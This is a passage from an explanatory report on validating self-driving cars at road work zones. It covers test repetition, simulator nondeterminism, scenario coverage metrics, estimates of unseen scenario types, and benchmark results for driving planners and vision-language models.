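One run is a poor test of a single condition, because the unreliable car passes it 70 per cent of the time. FMVSS 127 is strict because it applies the rule to many conditions. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing twenty of them, a car can fail only about one run in 390. Manufacturers who want to be confident of passing therefore have to build a much more reliable system than a single run could demonstrate.

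Euro NCAP's 2026 tests mostly add variations of a test instead of repeats. For a car following another that brakes, the old assessment had four test cases, while the new one has eleven combinations of speeds and seven impact positions. About 80 per cent of the points come from a standard range of conditions and 10 per cent from harder ones, such as higher speeds. The remaining 10 per cent come from "robustness layers", which are small changes to a standard test, such as altering the target's speed, heading or starting position, or letting a person drive the car instead of a robot.

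The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform with these changes. Euro NCAP then picks one change at random for each scenario and applies it in randomly chosen checks. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails that layer, and the remaining checks go ahead without the change. This is an improvement because a manufacturer can't prepare for one exact set-up. But Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's own data for changes to what the car sees, including roadside clutter such as cones. Independent tests would be most useful here, because cones badly affected some of the cars in Euro NCAP's research.

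For self-driving cars at work zones, the UN's requirement to explain every failure seems the most valuable of these rules. A displaced cone or a badly timed target vehicle is a good reason to discard a run. But if the set-up was correct, a failure is evidence that the car sometimes fails, even if it passes the next two runs.

### Repeating a trial in simulation

Simulated trials should be easy to repeat because engineers control the weather and traffic, but many simulators run on game engines, which are designed to be fast and smooth. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) tested how consistently CARLA, a widely used simulator, repeats the same trial. They ran each of six T-junction scenarios 1,000 times, with vehicles and pedestrians on fixed routes and no driving system involved. They also tested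 whether giving the computer other work at the same time affected repeatability.

When no vehicles were present, the pedestrians' paths were practically identical in every run. With vehicles, the variation depended on whether there was a collision. After a car hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation of a vehicle's position reached 59 centimetres in the worst scenario. Even the position of a car not involved in the collision began to vary about five seconds later. Without a collision, the highest standard deviation was 7 centimetres. Chance and colleagues set a limit of 1 centimetre, which they met by keeping the computer's load at 75 per cent or less and ignoring everything after a collision.

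In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 centimetres. Someone who stopped after 100 runs would have had a 74 per cent chance of seeing no error that large and might have called the simulator deterministic.

Chance and colleagues point out that a computer makes the same rounding error each time if it does the same sums in the same order, so rounding alone doesn't explain why results differ, though it is often blamed. The order can change when several processors share the work, and heavy load makes this more likely.

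A difference of a few centimetres between runs doesn't matter if the car stays well clear of the cones. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured how often differences between runs change the verdict. The study used five combinations of simulator and driving software, with 1,000 random tests for four of them and 100 for the slowest, and ran every test ten times. It judged each run on up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping clear of other vehicles. For the requirement with the most inconsistent verdicts, the share of tests that passed on some runs and failed on others ranged from 1 per cent in the simplest combination to 74 per cent in the worst.

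Most of the inconsistent tests don't appear to be simulator errors. When the researchers watched videos of 40 of them, they found physically impossible events in only one, in which the streets vanished under the car. In the other 39, the car hit a vehicle on some runs but not others, or failed to move off after a light turned green. Repeating tests also uncovered more failures. With a driving system called Pylot, the researchers found 19 tests in which the car failed to keep clear of another vehicle when they ran each test once, and 66 when they ran each test ten times.

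CARLA's results still varied in later work. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with a leading research driving system. The number of violations differed between runs in 96 of them, or 43.6 per cent. The verdict did not necessarily change in all 96, since a car that collides once on one run and twice on the next has failed both times. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave differing results, but those tests used different driving software and easier traffic, so the comparison is little evidence of which simulator is better.

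Osikowicz and colleagues also traced where the runs first diverged. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the difference appeared within the first three sets of sensor data, so the simulator had probably not set up the scene identically each time. A fault at start-up should be easier to correct than one spread throughout the simulation. In one scenario, a small difference at the start changed how a neighbouring car cut in. On some runs it got ahead of the self-driving car first and caused a severe crash, while on others it stayed slightly behind and the collision was mild enough for the self-driving car to continue.

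When a test fails only intermittently, engineers can try to shorten it. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) did this for a lift-control system and a small mobile robot in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. They removed parts of a test and ran the rest repeatedly to check that the failure still occurred. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. A work-zone test might start 100 metres before the taper instead of a mile, leaving less time for chance events to build up. The short test's failure rate is useful for finding the fault, but it doesn't estimate the rate on the full approach.

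A perfectly deterministic simulator would help engineers reproduce faults, but repeating a test 10,000 times would provide no more information than running it once, unless the driving software itself varied. The real car will encounter noise and late messages, so testers need a simulator that varies, but only when they choose. They also need to record the seed for each run so that they can replay any failure.

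### What public demonstrations can show

Online videos have reached far more people than any of this research. In March 2025 Mark Rober, an engineer and YouTuber, compared a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, with a car using Luminar's lidar. The Tesla hit a child-sized dummy in thick fog and in heavy artificial rain, then drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead, while the lidar car stopped each time.

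Rober used the same location and obstacles for both cars, but his video does not give the number of runs or a pass rate. Tesla's supporters objected that he had used Autopilot instead of the company's more advanced software, that the system seemed to switch off just before the wall, and that Luminar had helped with the demonstration. The choice of software matters a great deal for a claim about Tesla's best system. Soon afterwards, another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, tested the advanced software on a painted wall. An older Model Y did not stop for it, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software did. Rober's video shows that one version of Autopilot could miss such a wall, but not how often it would or whether a later version would too.

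In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi published a much larger test of driver assistance. It ran 36 models once through each of six dangerous scenarios, including roadworks, on a closed motorway, for a total of 216 runs. Two Tesla models did best, passing five scenarios each. Huawei's alliance of car brands dismissed the exercise as a so-called test and declined to comment further. Other critics asked whether every car had met the same speeds and gaps, which is a fair question when a target vehicle has to move at the right moment. With only one run per scenario, a badly timed target can produce the same result as a weak system.

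Chance also makes the ranking uncertain. If two cars each had a 50 per cent chance of passing each scenario, their scores out of six would differ by at least two points 39 per cent of the time. Among 36 such cars, about four would score five or six by luck alone. The two Teslas' scores are harder to explain by chance, since the cars come from the same maker and use related software, but small differences lower down the table mean very little.

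The results are more informative about the cars as a group. When many models from different makers fail at the same roadworks, bad luck can't explain all the failures, and drivers have good reason to keep watching the road there. A recorded failure proves that a system can fail, provided the set-up was sound. A single pass is much weaker evidence, because at 95 per cent confidence it rules out only failure probabilities above 95 per cent. With the same 216 runs, Dongchedi could have tested nine cars four times in each scenario. The ranking would have been less popular, but it would have shown which failures happened every time.

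## What would it mean to cover all the work zones a car might meet?

A developer can't test a car at every possible work zone, so covering them all has to mean testing at least one example of every kind. How much a test covers then depends on how the developer defines the kinds. Dongchedi ran the 36 car models it tested through a single roadworks scenario. That is complete coverage if all roadworks count as one kind, but almost none if every arrangement of cones counts as a separate kind.

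### From a sentence to a test

Engineers usually turn a situation into a test in stages. A *functional scenario* describes the situation in words, such as "a taper closes the right lane of a freeway at night". A *logical scenario* sets a range for each parameter, such as an approach speed of 55 to 70 mph, cones 40 to 80 feet apart and up to three cones missing. A *concrete scenario* has one value from each range, such as 62 mph, 65 feet and the seventh cone missing. A logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, because parameters such as speed can take any value in their range.

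Xie and colleagues built 24 simulated work zone templates of this kind, which they can place on any stretch of simulated road. They generated 312 concrete episodes from the templates, an average of 13 from each.

To get a finite number of tests, testers choose a few values for each parameter. One way to do this for a freeway lane closure uses 12 parameters.

| Factor | Four values |
|---|---|
| Taper length, compared with the federal manual | half, three-quarters, equal, longer |
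| Device | cones, drums, vertical panels, barricades |
| Spacing | 35, 50, 65, 130 feet |
| Missing devices | none, one, two together, three together |
| Advance warning signs | three, two, one, none |
| Arrow board | arrow, caution pattern, switched off, absent |
| Workers | none, well behind the cones, beside the cones, in the open lane |
| Old lane lines | removed, half removed, faded, fully visible |
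| Light | day, low sun, dusk, night |
| Weather | dry, rain, fog, snow |
| Traffic in the next lane | none, light, dense, stopped |
| Stored map | correct, closure in the wrong place, last week's layout, no closure |

These give 4^12, or 16,777,216, combinations. At 65 mph, a car takes about a minute to get from the first warning sign to the end of the taper, so simulating every combination once in real time would take about 32 years. A thousand computers could do it in 12 days, which a large developer could afford. But eight more such factors would raise that to about 2,000 years, and the table leaves out curves, hills, exit ramps and emergency vehicles. The developer would also need to repeat the simulations for each software release, and to run each combination several times if the results vary.

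Testers can leave out some combinations, such as snow in Phoenix. They should be more careful about leaving out illegal ones, like a taper half the required length, because crews make mistakes. Testing only a few values also leaves gaps. A car that fails only when cones are 90 to 110 feet apart would pass at all four spacings in the table.

*Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (Amersbach and Winner, 2019) estimated that replacing the billions of test miles that statistical arguments require would take about ten times as many scenarios as a developer could feasibly simulate. Computing has become cheaper since then, but developers still have to choose which scenarios to run, and they need a way to measure how good that choice is.

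### Ticking off the listed conditions

ISO 34503, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for describing an ODD, requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD description to analyse coverage (ISO, 2023). The simplest way is to calculate the share of listed conditions that appear in at least one trial.

That share can reach 100 per cent with very little testing of work zones. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British forerunner of the standard, gives "road works" a single entry among temporary structures, next to refuse collection. It lists cones separately as an example of "solid barriers" at the road's edge, which is a poor description of cones standing 65 feet apart. Rain gets more detail, with five suggested bands from under 2.5 millimetres an hour to over 100. The list has no entry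 for a missing cone or an outdated map, though developers may add their own. The draft of the international standard (ISO, 2022) also treats all attributes as equally important, so a simple share of the list would give roadworks the same weight as any other entry.

ISO accepts that no practical description of a car's operational design domain (ODD) will include everything in the target operational domain, its term for the place where the car will drive. Tests that cover the whole ODD can therefore still miss conditions the car will meet on the road. ISO's draft also calls for tests across the ODD's boundary and outside it, so a developer that excludes work zones from its ODD would still have to test how the car handles them.

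A finer measure comes from de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*. They sort recorded scenarios into categories, such as a vehicle cutting in, and add tags, such as "truck". The coverage is

coverage = sum of min(n, N) / (n × number of pairings),

where N is how many scenarios have a particular pairing of category and tag, and n is how many the developer wants for each pairing. Suppose a developer wants ten trials for each of six pairings, such as "lane closure, night" and "lane shift, rain", and has 40, 12, 10, 7, 3 and 0. Only the first ten of each count, so the coverage is 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. The limit prevents a large number of easy trials from making up for missing ones.

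De Gelder and colleagues applied this to over 200,000 scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways. With ten categories and 18 tags, they got 100 per cent coverage for n = 10. The tags describe the surrounding vehicles and what they do. None concerns roadworks, so coverage would be the same even if the recordings contained no work zones.

They also found that about 75 per cent of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100 per cent without any new recordings. They point out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would be enough on their own to reach 100 per cent.

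### Pairs and triples of conditions

A car may handle darkness alone and missing cones alone but fail when it meets both. Testing each condition separately can miss this. A *covering array* is a set of trials that includes every combination of values for any two factors at least once. Stronger arrays do the same for any three factors.

Four factors with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine trials are enough to include all the pairs:

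| Trial | Light | Weather | Cones missing | Traffic in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | None | None |
| 2 | Day | Rain | One | Light |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Three | Dense |
| 4 | Dusk | Dry | One | Dense |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Three | None |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | None | Light |
| 7 | Night | Dry | Three | Light |
| 8 | Night | Rain | None | Dense |
| 9 | Night | Fog | One | None |

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. For the 12 factors in the earlier table, 32 well-chosen trials can include all 1,056 pairs of values. Simulating those trials would take about half an hour, compared with 32 years for every combination. Including all 14,080 triples takes no more than about 600 trials.

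Testers who rely on these arrays assume that most faults need only two or three conditions to coincide. This is plausible for some failures on the road. If Koopman is right that Waymo's cars entered closed Bay Area lanes to get around backed-up traffic, the main conditions were a closed lane and stopped traffic beside it. An array would have included that pair if the testers had thought to make traffic a factor.

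An array of pairs can miss a fault that needs three conditions. A car that fails only at night, in rain and with a cone missing would pass all nine trials, because the only trial on a rainy night has no missing cones. The array can also miss an intermittent fault. Night and fog occur together only in trial 9, so if the car fails half the time in those conditions, the testers have a 50 per cent chance of missing the fault. When a trial fails, any of its six pairs could be responsible, and finding the right one takes more runs. As with other selected trials, the share that fail doesn't estimate the probability of failure on the road.

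### Common kinds and different behaviours

Weighting each kind of work zone by how often cars meet it gives a coverage figure closer to the risk in service. Suppose the 100 most common of the 1,728 kinds counted earlier make up 90 per cent of encounters. A developer that tests only those 100 has covered about 6 per cent of the kinds, but its weighted coverage is 90 per cent.

At the 10,000 work zones a day that Waymo reports, the remaining 10 per cent would still be about 1,000 a day of an untested kind. A developer also needs to test some rare kinds whatever their weight. Workers rarely stand in the open lane, for example, but a failure there could kill someone. A developer that bases its weights on counts of work zones along its cars' current routes will get the wrong weights for the next city.

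Testers can also measure coverage of what the software or the car does. For ordinary software, engineers count how many lines or branches of the program the tests run. This is much less useful for a neural network, which carries out nearly the same calculations for an empty road as for a row of cones. Some researchers instead measure how many of the network's internal units the tests activate, but activating most of them doesn't show that the network's outputs were right.

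*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a list of 21 driving behaviours, each combined with the conditions a car is designed to drive in. A developer could then count merging at night separately from merging by day. It could also search its fleet's records for the combinations its cars have already driven, though the paper leaves this for future work. Such a search could miss the worst failures, because if a car drives through a closure without recognising it, the record may look like ordinary lane-keeping.

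Measuring behaviour catches a problem that listing situations misses. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that changes lanes into a gap and comes too close to another vehicle. A later version keeps a larger safety distance, so in the same test it doesn't change lanes. The scenario still counts as covered, but it no longer tests a lane change. The same could happen at a taper if an update made a car stop instead of merging. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing and that each new system needs new test cases.

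### How many kinds are still missing?

Even a developer that has tested every kind of work zone in its records needs to know how many kinds its cars haven't met yet. The *coupon collector's problem* gives a first idea. If there are 100 equally likely types and each encounter is an independent draw, the average number of draws needed to see them all is

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519.

Finding the last few types takes up most of the search. If there are 100 equally likely types and 99 have turned up, finding the last one takes another 100 work zones on average. Finding all of 1,728 equally likely types takes about 13,900 work zones on average.

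Real scenario types are not equally likely, and nobody knows how many there are. Hauer and colleagues therefore start with the types already in a database and their frequencies, then add one imaginary undiscovered type, whose frequency the tester chooses. They simulate random draws to find how many scenarios the tester would need to record to have, for example, a 99 per cent chance of seeing every type, including the imaginary one. If the database is already larger than that, the tester can stop collecting.

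In one of the paper's examples, a database has 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. To find a type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, the tester needs 46,561 scenarios, so the list of types is complete down to that frequency. To find a type that makes up one in 100,000, the tester needs 512,982 and has to keep collecting. The frequencies are invented in three of the paper's four examples, including this one.

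This is nearly the same calculation as the bound for trials without a failure. For a type that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, at 95 per cent, Hauer and colleagues get about 2,990 samples, and the zero-failure bound gives 2,995. The results are close because the missing type is so rare that all the others usually turn up before it does. The same conditions therefore apply, and Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country won't reveal what happens in the mountains. They slightly overstate the result when they say there is a 99 per cent probability that no such type exists. The calculation shows that if it did exist, it would very probably have turned up already.

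Their method considers one missing type at a time and doesn't estimate how often a car would meet any of the missing types. The *Good–Turing estimate* does this. It is named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking during the Second World War. The estimate is

chance that the next one is new ≈ types seen exactly once / total number seen.

If a developer has recorded 500 work zones, and 60 types appear only once, the chance that the next work zone is of a new type is about 60/500, or 12 per cent. The estimate comes from removing each of the 500 in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 499. For 60 of them it doesn't, so each of those would have been new to a developer who had recorded only the others.

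With 500 work zones, the estimate is uncertain by a few percentage points. At 12 per cent, a fleet that meets 10,000 work zones a day would meet about 1,200 whose types are missing from the developer's records. Many of these would be harmless, since a car that has never seen a green cone may treat it like an orange one. The developer would still need to measure how often its car fails at new types, which it could do by keeping some types out of training and testing the car on them.

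### What counts as a new kind?

The answer depends on how finely the developer sorts work zones into types. If it sorts the same 500 work zones into the six layouts that Xie and colleagues use, every type will probably appear many times, and the Good–Turing estimate will be zero. If it treats each exact arrangement of cones as a type, all 500 will appear once and the estimate will be 100 per cent. The number of draws the coupon collector needs also changes, from about 15 for six equally likely layouts to a number that grows without limit as the types are defined more finely.

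Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues demonstrated this with real recordings in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025). They used a neural network to sort three-second clips of German motorway traffic into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then applied Hauer and colleagues' method, assuming an imaginary type that makes up one in 1,000 clips and setting the confidence level at 95 per cent.

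| Categories in use | Clips needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

They trained the network on 9,841 clips. That is more than twice the number needed for 64 categories, but only a third of the number needed for 128. Hauer and colleagues had concluded that the number of types hardly matters, because in most of their examples no known type was rarer than the imaginary one. Dividing the data more finely creates rare categories, so collecting every category takes longer.

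The exact numbers don't show how much motorway traffic a developer should record. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right and staying in lane each made up about a third of the clips, which made lane changes far more common than on a real motorway. They also ran far fewer simulations than their formula called for and found no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

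A sensible rule would be to put two work zones in the same category if success at one is good evidence of success at the other. In the terms used earlier for clustered trials, the correlation ρ within a category should be close to 1. A developer can check this by testing several work zones from one category. If the car passes some every time and fails others every time, the category is too broad. The right categories therefore depend on the software and may change after an update. A car that relies on the arrow board needs separate categories for boards that are on and off. A car that follows the cones may need more categories for different cone spacings.

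The list also has to vary by country. Xie and colleagues' simulator can switch between six sets of rules, for Australia, China, the Nordic countries, the United States, the German-speaking countries and Europe more generally. Its catalogue has 44 variations of barriers and 14 of cones and similar markers. Multiplying the 24 templates by six sets of rules gives 144 kinds of work zone, before counting changes in light or weather.

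The correct action in scenes that look the same can differ from place to place. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) used 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving in six countries to test AI models that answer questions about images. In the United States and China, for example, a driver may usually turn right at a red light, but in Japan this is generally illegal. For the openly available models, accuracy on the same type of task varied by tens of percentage points between countries, mainly because the models didn't apply the local rule correctly and less often because they misread the image. Although the benchmark didn't test driving itself, a developer that enters a new country can't assume that a familiar-looking scene is already covered. Local practice can differ within a country too, as with the traffic breaks that California's highway patrol uses.

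### Known and unknown hazards

The standard ISO 21448 covers harm that can happen when nothing in the car has broken, for example when a working camera records a row of cones and the software doesn't recognise it as a closure. It sorts scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The aim is to discover unknown hazards and make the known ones rare or harmless. A condition that sets off the dangerous behaviour, such as a missing cone, is called a *triggering condition*.

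Developers can calculate the risk from hazards they know about. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) puts an upper limit on the probability of harm by adding up the contributions of all identified triggering conditions. Suppose that one taper in 50 has a missing cone, that the car enters the closed lane at one in 200 of those, and that one such entry in 100 injures a worker. Missing cones then contribute 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/100, or one injury per million tapers. The total is an upper limit only if the identified conditions include every one that leads to harm.

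For the rest, the standard requires developers to show that "the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence", as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes it. Developers can look for unknown hazards by varying the parameters of a scenario systematically or at random. This can find dangerous combinations that nobody had thought of, but only combinations of the parameters already chosen. For example, no setting of the 12 factors in the earlier table produces a police traffic break, which involves no cones.

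*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that it may also cost too much to find enough of the unknown hazards when there are a great many triggering conditions, each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 such conditions, and each causes a failure once in ten million encounters. Together they cause one failure in every 1,000 encounters. Finding and correcting 100 of them would take a developer a lot of work and reduce the failure probability by only 1 per cent.

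### The tester's own list

One objection to all these measures is that they compare the tests with a list the testers wrote themselves. Roßberg and colleagues criticize tags for this reason, since tags depend heavily on expert knowledge and can't reveal a scenario that no tag describes. Having a neural network form the categories only partly avoids the problem. Their network received the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so it couldn't have formed a category for missing cones.

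There is also no agreed point at which a list is good enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists at nine companies in six countries, and none reported an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. Some relied partly on engineering experience, and time and budgets also influenced how much they tested. Most of the nine worked for carmakers, and seven were recruited through existing contacts, so the interviews may have missed better methods at robotaxi companies.

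A low coverage score is useful even if the list of situations is incomplete. If a developer has never tested a taper at night in rain, that gap is real whoever wrote the list, and the developer can fill it. A score of 100 per cent is much weaker evidence that no gaps remain, because it may only mean that the list was short.

Testers can also combine their list with other people's, so that it depends less on their own choices. The European project SUNRISE has linked separate scenario databases so that developers can search them together, and a related project, SYNERGIES, is developing measures of how representative and complete the databases are, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). Pooling helps most if the databases come from different roads and different collectors, because even ten databases of clear motorways would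 contain few work zones.

Comparing two separate lists can even help estimate how many kinds of work zone both have missed. Suppose one team lists 80 kinds and another lists 50, with 40 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's kinds, so its 50 are probably about half of the total, or about 100. The two lists together have 90, leaving about ten that neither team thought of. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations by catching, marking and releasing fish. For work zones, the estimate is likely to be too low because both teams will think of the obvious kinds and overlook the same strange ones.

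The most convincing reply is to keep looking for new kinds of work zone after the cars enter service. *Positive Trust Balance* notes that a 2019 revision of ISO 21448 added a section on field monitoring. But a developer can't rely only on its cars to report unfamiliar work zones, since a car that doesn't recognise a closure won't report it. The developer also needs records that other people keep, such as those from the cameras on the Austin school district's buses. For freeways, it could compare each closure on the road authorities' schedules with the logs of the cars that passed it, and investigate every closure that the cars did not register. Emergency closures and traffic breaks don't appear on those schedules, so it would need police records for them.

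## How well do current driving models handle recorded work zones?

Research driving models still handle many work zones badly. One test used 2,201 scenarios reconstructed from real work zones. It was closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions changed what it encountered next. The best planner averaged 57.5 points out of 100, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every cone. In an open-loop test, the system only predicts a path, which researchers compare with a recording. Most of the models in these tests come from universities and AI companies, and none is the software that drives Waymo's taxis.

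### Finding the cones

For a long time researchers had few recorded work zones to test on. nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, has only 19 sequences that include one. For *ROADWork Dataset* (2024), Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues collected 7,416 images of more than 5,000 work zones in 18 American cities. They took about a third of the images while driving around Pittsburgh and found the rest in an open collection of phone videos recorded for road inspection. They labelled 15 kinds of object, along with 8,242 signs bearing 360 different texts.

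Software that detects cones and similar objects searched the videos, and people then chose images by hand. This method would miss a work zone in which the software recognised nothing. Nearly all the images show daytime scenes in good weather, although most fatal work-zone crashes happen at night.

Two general-purpose detectors, which look for whatever object a user names, scored 2.9 and 4.2 for average precision on these images. Average precision measures how well a detector finds and outlines objects, on a scale from 0 to 100. A detector trained on ROADWork scored about 30. Xie and colleagues later reached 43 with a newer detector trained on both ROADWork and simulated images, but the same detector scored under 6 when trained on simulated images alone. A car's cameras capture each cone in many successive frames, so a low score on single images doesn't mean the car would miss the cone in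 all of them.

Driving software also needs to interpret the objects it detects. In one ROADWork sequence, a worker holds up a STOP sign, a truck passes, and the worker turns the sign to SLOW. Software that detects only "worker" and "sign" can't determine that the car may now go.

### Drawing a path on a photograph

Most ROADWork videos also reveal the path that the human driver took, so researchers can check whether a model would choose a similar one. In *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this for six vision-language models, which process images and text together. Three were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL) and three were for driving (DriveLM, SimLingo and RoboTron-Drive). They counted a case as a failure if the model's path was more than 50 pixels from the driver's on average and more than 100 pixels away at the end.

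The models failed in 68 per cent of cases. A scenario counts as failed if more than half of its cases fail. GPT-4o failed in the fewest scenarios (70 per cent) and SimLingo in the most (82 per cent).

Liao and colleagues then took the scenes in which every model failed and grouped them by how objects were arranged around the car. After checking the groups by hand, they settled on eight patterns. They also built a system called REACT-Drive, which turns past failures into rules, such as which side to pass on, and into short programs that carry out those rules. In a new scene, it searches for a similar past failure and runs the program stored with it.

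| Failure pattern | Final error, six models (pixels) | Final error, REACT-Drive (pixels) | Collisions, six models | Collisions, REACT-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense drums or cones on the sidewalk | 318 | 122 | 14% | 0% |
| Dead-end road | 550 | 110 | 8% | 2% |
| Large work vehicles in the way | 238 | 118 | 12% | 0% |
| Borrowing another lane | 326 | 38 | 12% | 17% |
| Lane shift | 392 | 146 | 6% | 3% |
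| Overreaction to signs | 308 | 83 | 6% | 0% |
| Accelerating out of the work zone | 329 | 69 | 7% | 0% |
| Turning through the work zone | 514 | 127 | 8% | 12% |

REACT-Drive greatly reduced the error, but its average errors of 55 pixels along the path and 102 at the end are still just above the limits that defined a failure. Liao and colleagues attribute these averages to Qwen2.5 in one table and to GPT-4o in another. Collisions became more common in two of the patterns, which the researchers say is because even the correct path there can run close to the cones.

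The system also depends on having a similar failure in its database. When the database covered the other seven patterns but not turning, the final error on turns was 275 pixels, more than twice the figure in the table. Liao and colleagues tested the system on 100 images from 15 further work zones but did not let it drive a car, which they considered too dangerous.

Pixel error is a poor measure of danger. With a typical phone camera, 50 pixels is about 17 centimetres on the road five metres ahead, but almost a full lane at 100 metres. Paths with larger errors can also be safer. On dead-end roads, SimLingo's paths were 419 pixels from the driver's on average and 4 per cent of them hit something, while Qwen2.5's were 231 pixels away and 38 per cent hit something. Measuring distance from the driver's path also treats that path as the only right answer, even where two lanes were open.

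In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on ROADWork to explain its decision before drawing a path, for example that it will steer left because cones close the right lane. Another AI model wrote the training explanations, using a list of the objects in each scene so that it would mention the cones instead of more familiar things such as traffic lights. In a final stage of training, they rewarded the driving model when the direction it stated matched the path it drew.

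Compared with training on paths alone, the full method cut the average error by 12 per cent, from 12.1 to 10.7 pixels, and halved the collision rate, from 14.7 to 7.0 per cent. The stated direction matched the path every time. This match is no evidence that the decisions were right, because the stated direction and the path can both lead into a closed lane.

The collision rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Jiang and colleagues tested 2,032 frames from only 110 video clips, about 18 from each. The collisions occurred in seven per cent of the frames, or 143, which could come from as few as eight clips. In that case, the model would be failing repeatedly at eight work zones and driving through the other 102 without a collision.

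Jiang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2 without special training. Its average error was 16 pixels and its final error 47, well within the limits that Liao and colleagues used, though 17 per cent of its paths hit something. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-4o, but the task was also different. Jiang and colleagues supplied three frames and the car's last five positions, and asked for its path over the next six seconds. The 68 per cent figure therefore describes older models in one set-up.

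### How Waymo picked its rare segments

Waymo has published its own open-loop benchmark, *WOD-E2E* (2025), which covers rare situations in general, not just work zones. It contains 4,021 segments, about 12 hours of driving, chosen to show situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of everyday driving. If that is their combined share of driving time, Waymo needed at least 40,000 hours of recordings to find them. *HERMES* (2026), which uses the benchmark, lists 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing.

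Waymo scores a model's path partly by human raters' preferences, not only by its distance from the path the driver took. This is an improvement for work zones, where several paths may be good. But a company can select only from situations its cars have already encountered.

### From a dashcam video to a closed-loop test

Open-loop tests miss errors that build up. If a model's path drifts towards the cones in the first second, the next picture still comes from where the human driver was, so the model never has to recover.

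Many of the researchers behind ROADWork have since turned its videos into closed-loop tests, using a method called Dash2Sim. The first difficulty is that video from one moving camera doesn't show how large things are, because a street twice as large, filmed from a car going twice as fast, would look the same. Ghosh and colleagues solve this by matching the video with Google Street View pictures taken at recorded positions on the same street. On nuScenes recordings, which include accurate positions, this recovered the scale to within 0.3 per cent. Without Street View, the reconstruction failed in more than half of the scenes.

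Other software then detects the cones, signs and vehicles, tracks them from frame to frame and places them in three dimensions. Dash2Sim adds a road map from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, and loads the scene into a simulator called nuPlan. A planner then drives a simulated car in nuPlan for 15 seconds. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow simple rules for keeping their distance. The full benchmark, ROADWork4D, has 4,244 scenarios from 17 cities.

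To find usable reconstructions, the researchers replayed the human driver's route and scored it as if a planner had chosen it. The drivers had all got through without an incident, so a low score probably meant that the reconstruction or the map was wrong. For instance, if Dash2Sim had put a cone in the driver's path, the replay would have hit it. The replay scored more than 90 out of 100 in 2,201 scenarios (52 per cent), which the researchers kept for testing planners.

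Many of the other 2,043 may be accurate. nuPlan deducts points for hard braking and for crossing into an oncoming lane, even when the cones leave no other way through. The map can also be out of date, as with one street that has four lanes in the video and two in OpenStreetMap. Even on nuPlan's own set of difficult recordings, which came from cars with far better sensors, replayed human driving averages only 85.

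The check may therefore have removed many of the strangest work zones, where correct driving breaks the usual rules. Ghosh and colleagues found that each city's share of the scenarios stayed about the same, but this doesn't show that the remaining scenarios are as hard as the removed ones.

### Which lanes may the car use?

Ghosh and colleagues tested five planners, none of which had trained on these work zones. The learned planners imitate the human driving in nuPlan's recordings, while a rule-based planner follows instructions that engineers wrote. The hybrid planner is a version of Pluto that adds a rule-based safety mechanism to the learned part. In the tests scored below, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

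| Planner | Type | Channel-sensitive score | Channel-insensitive score | Channel-sensitive, no moving traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 43.0 | 31.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 53.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 |
| Pluto with safety rules | Hybrid | 57.5 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

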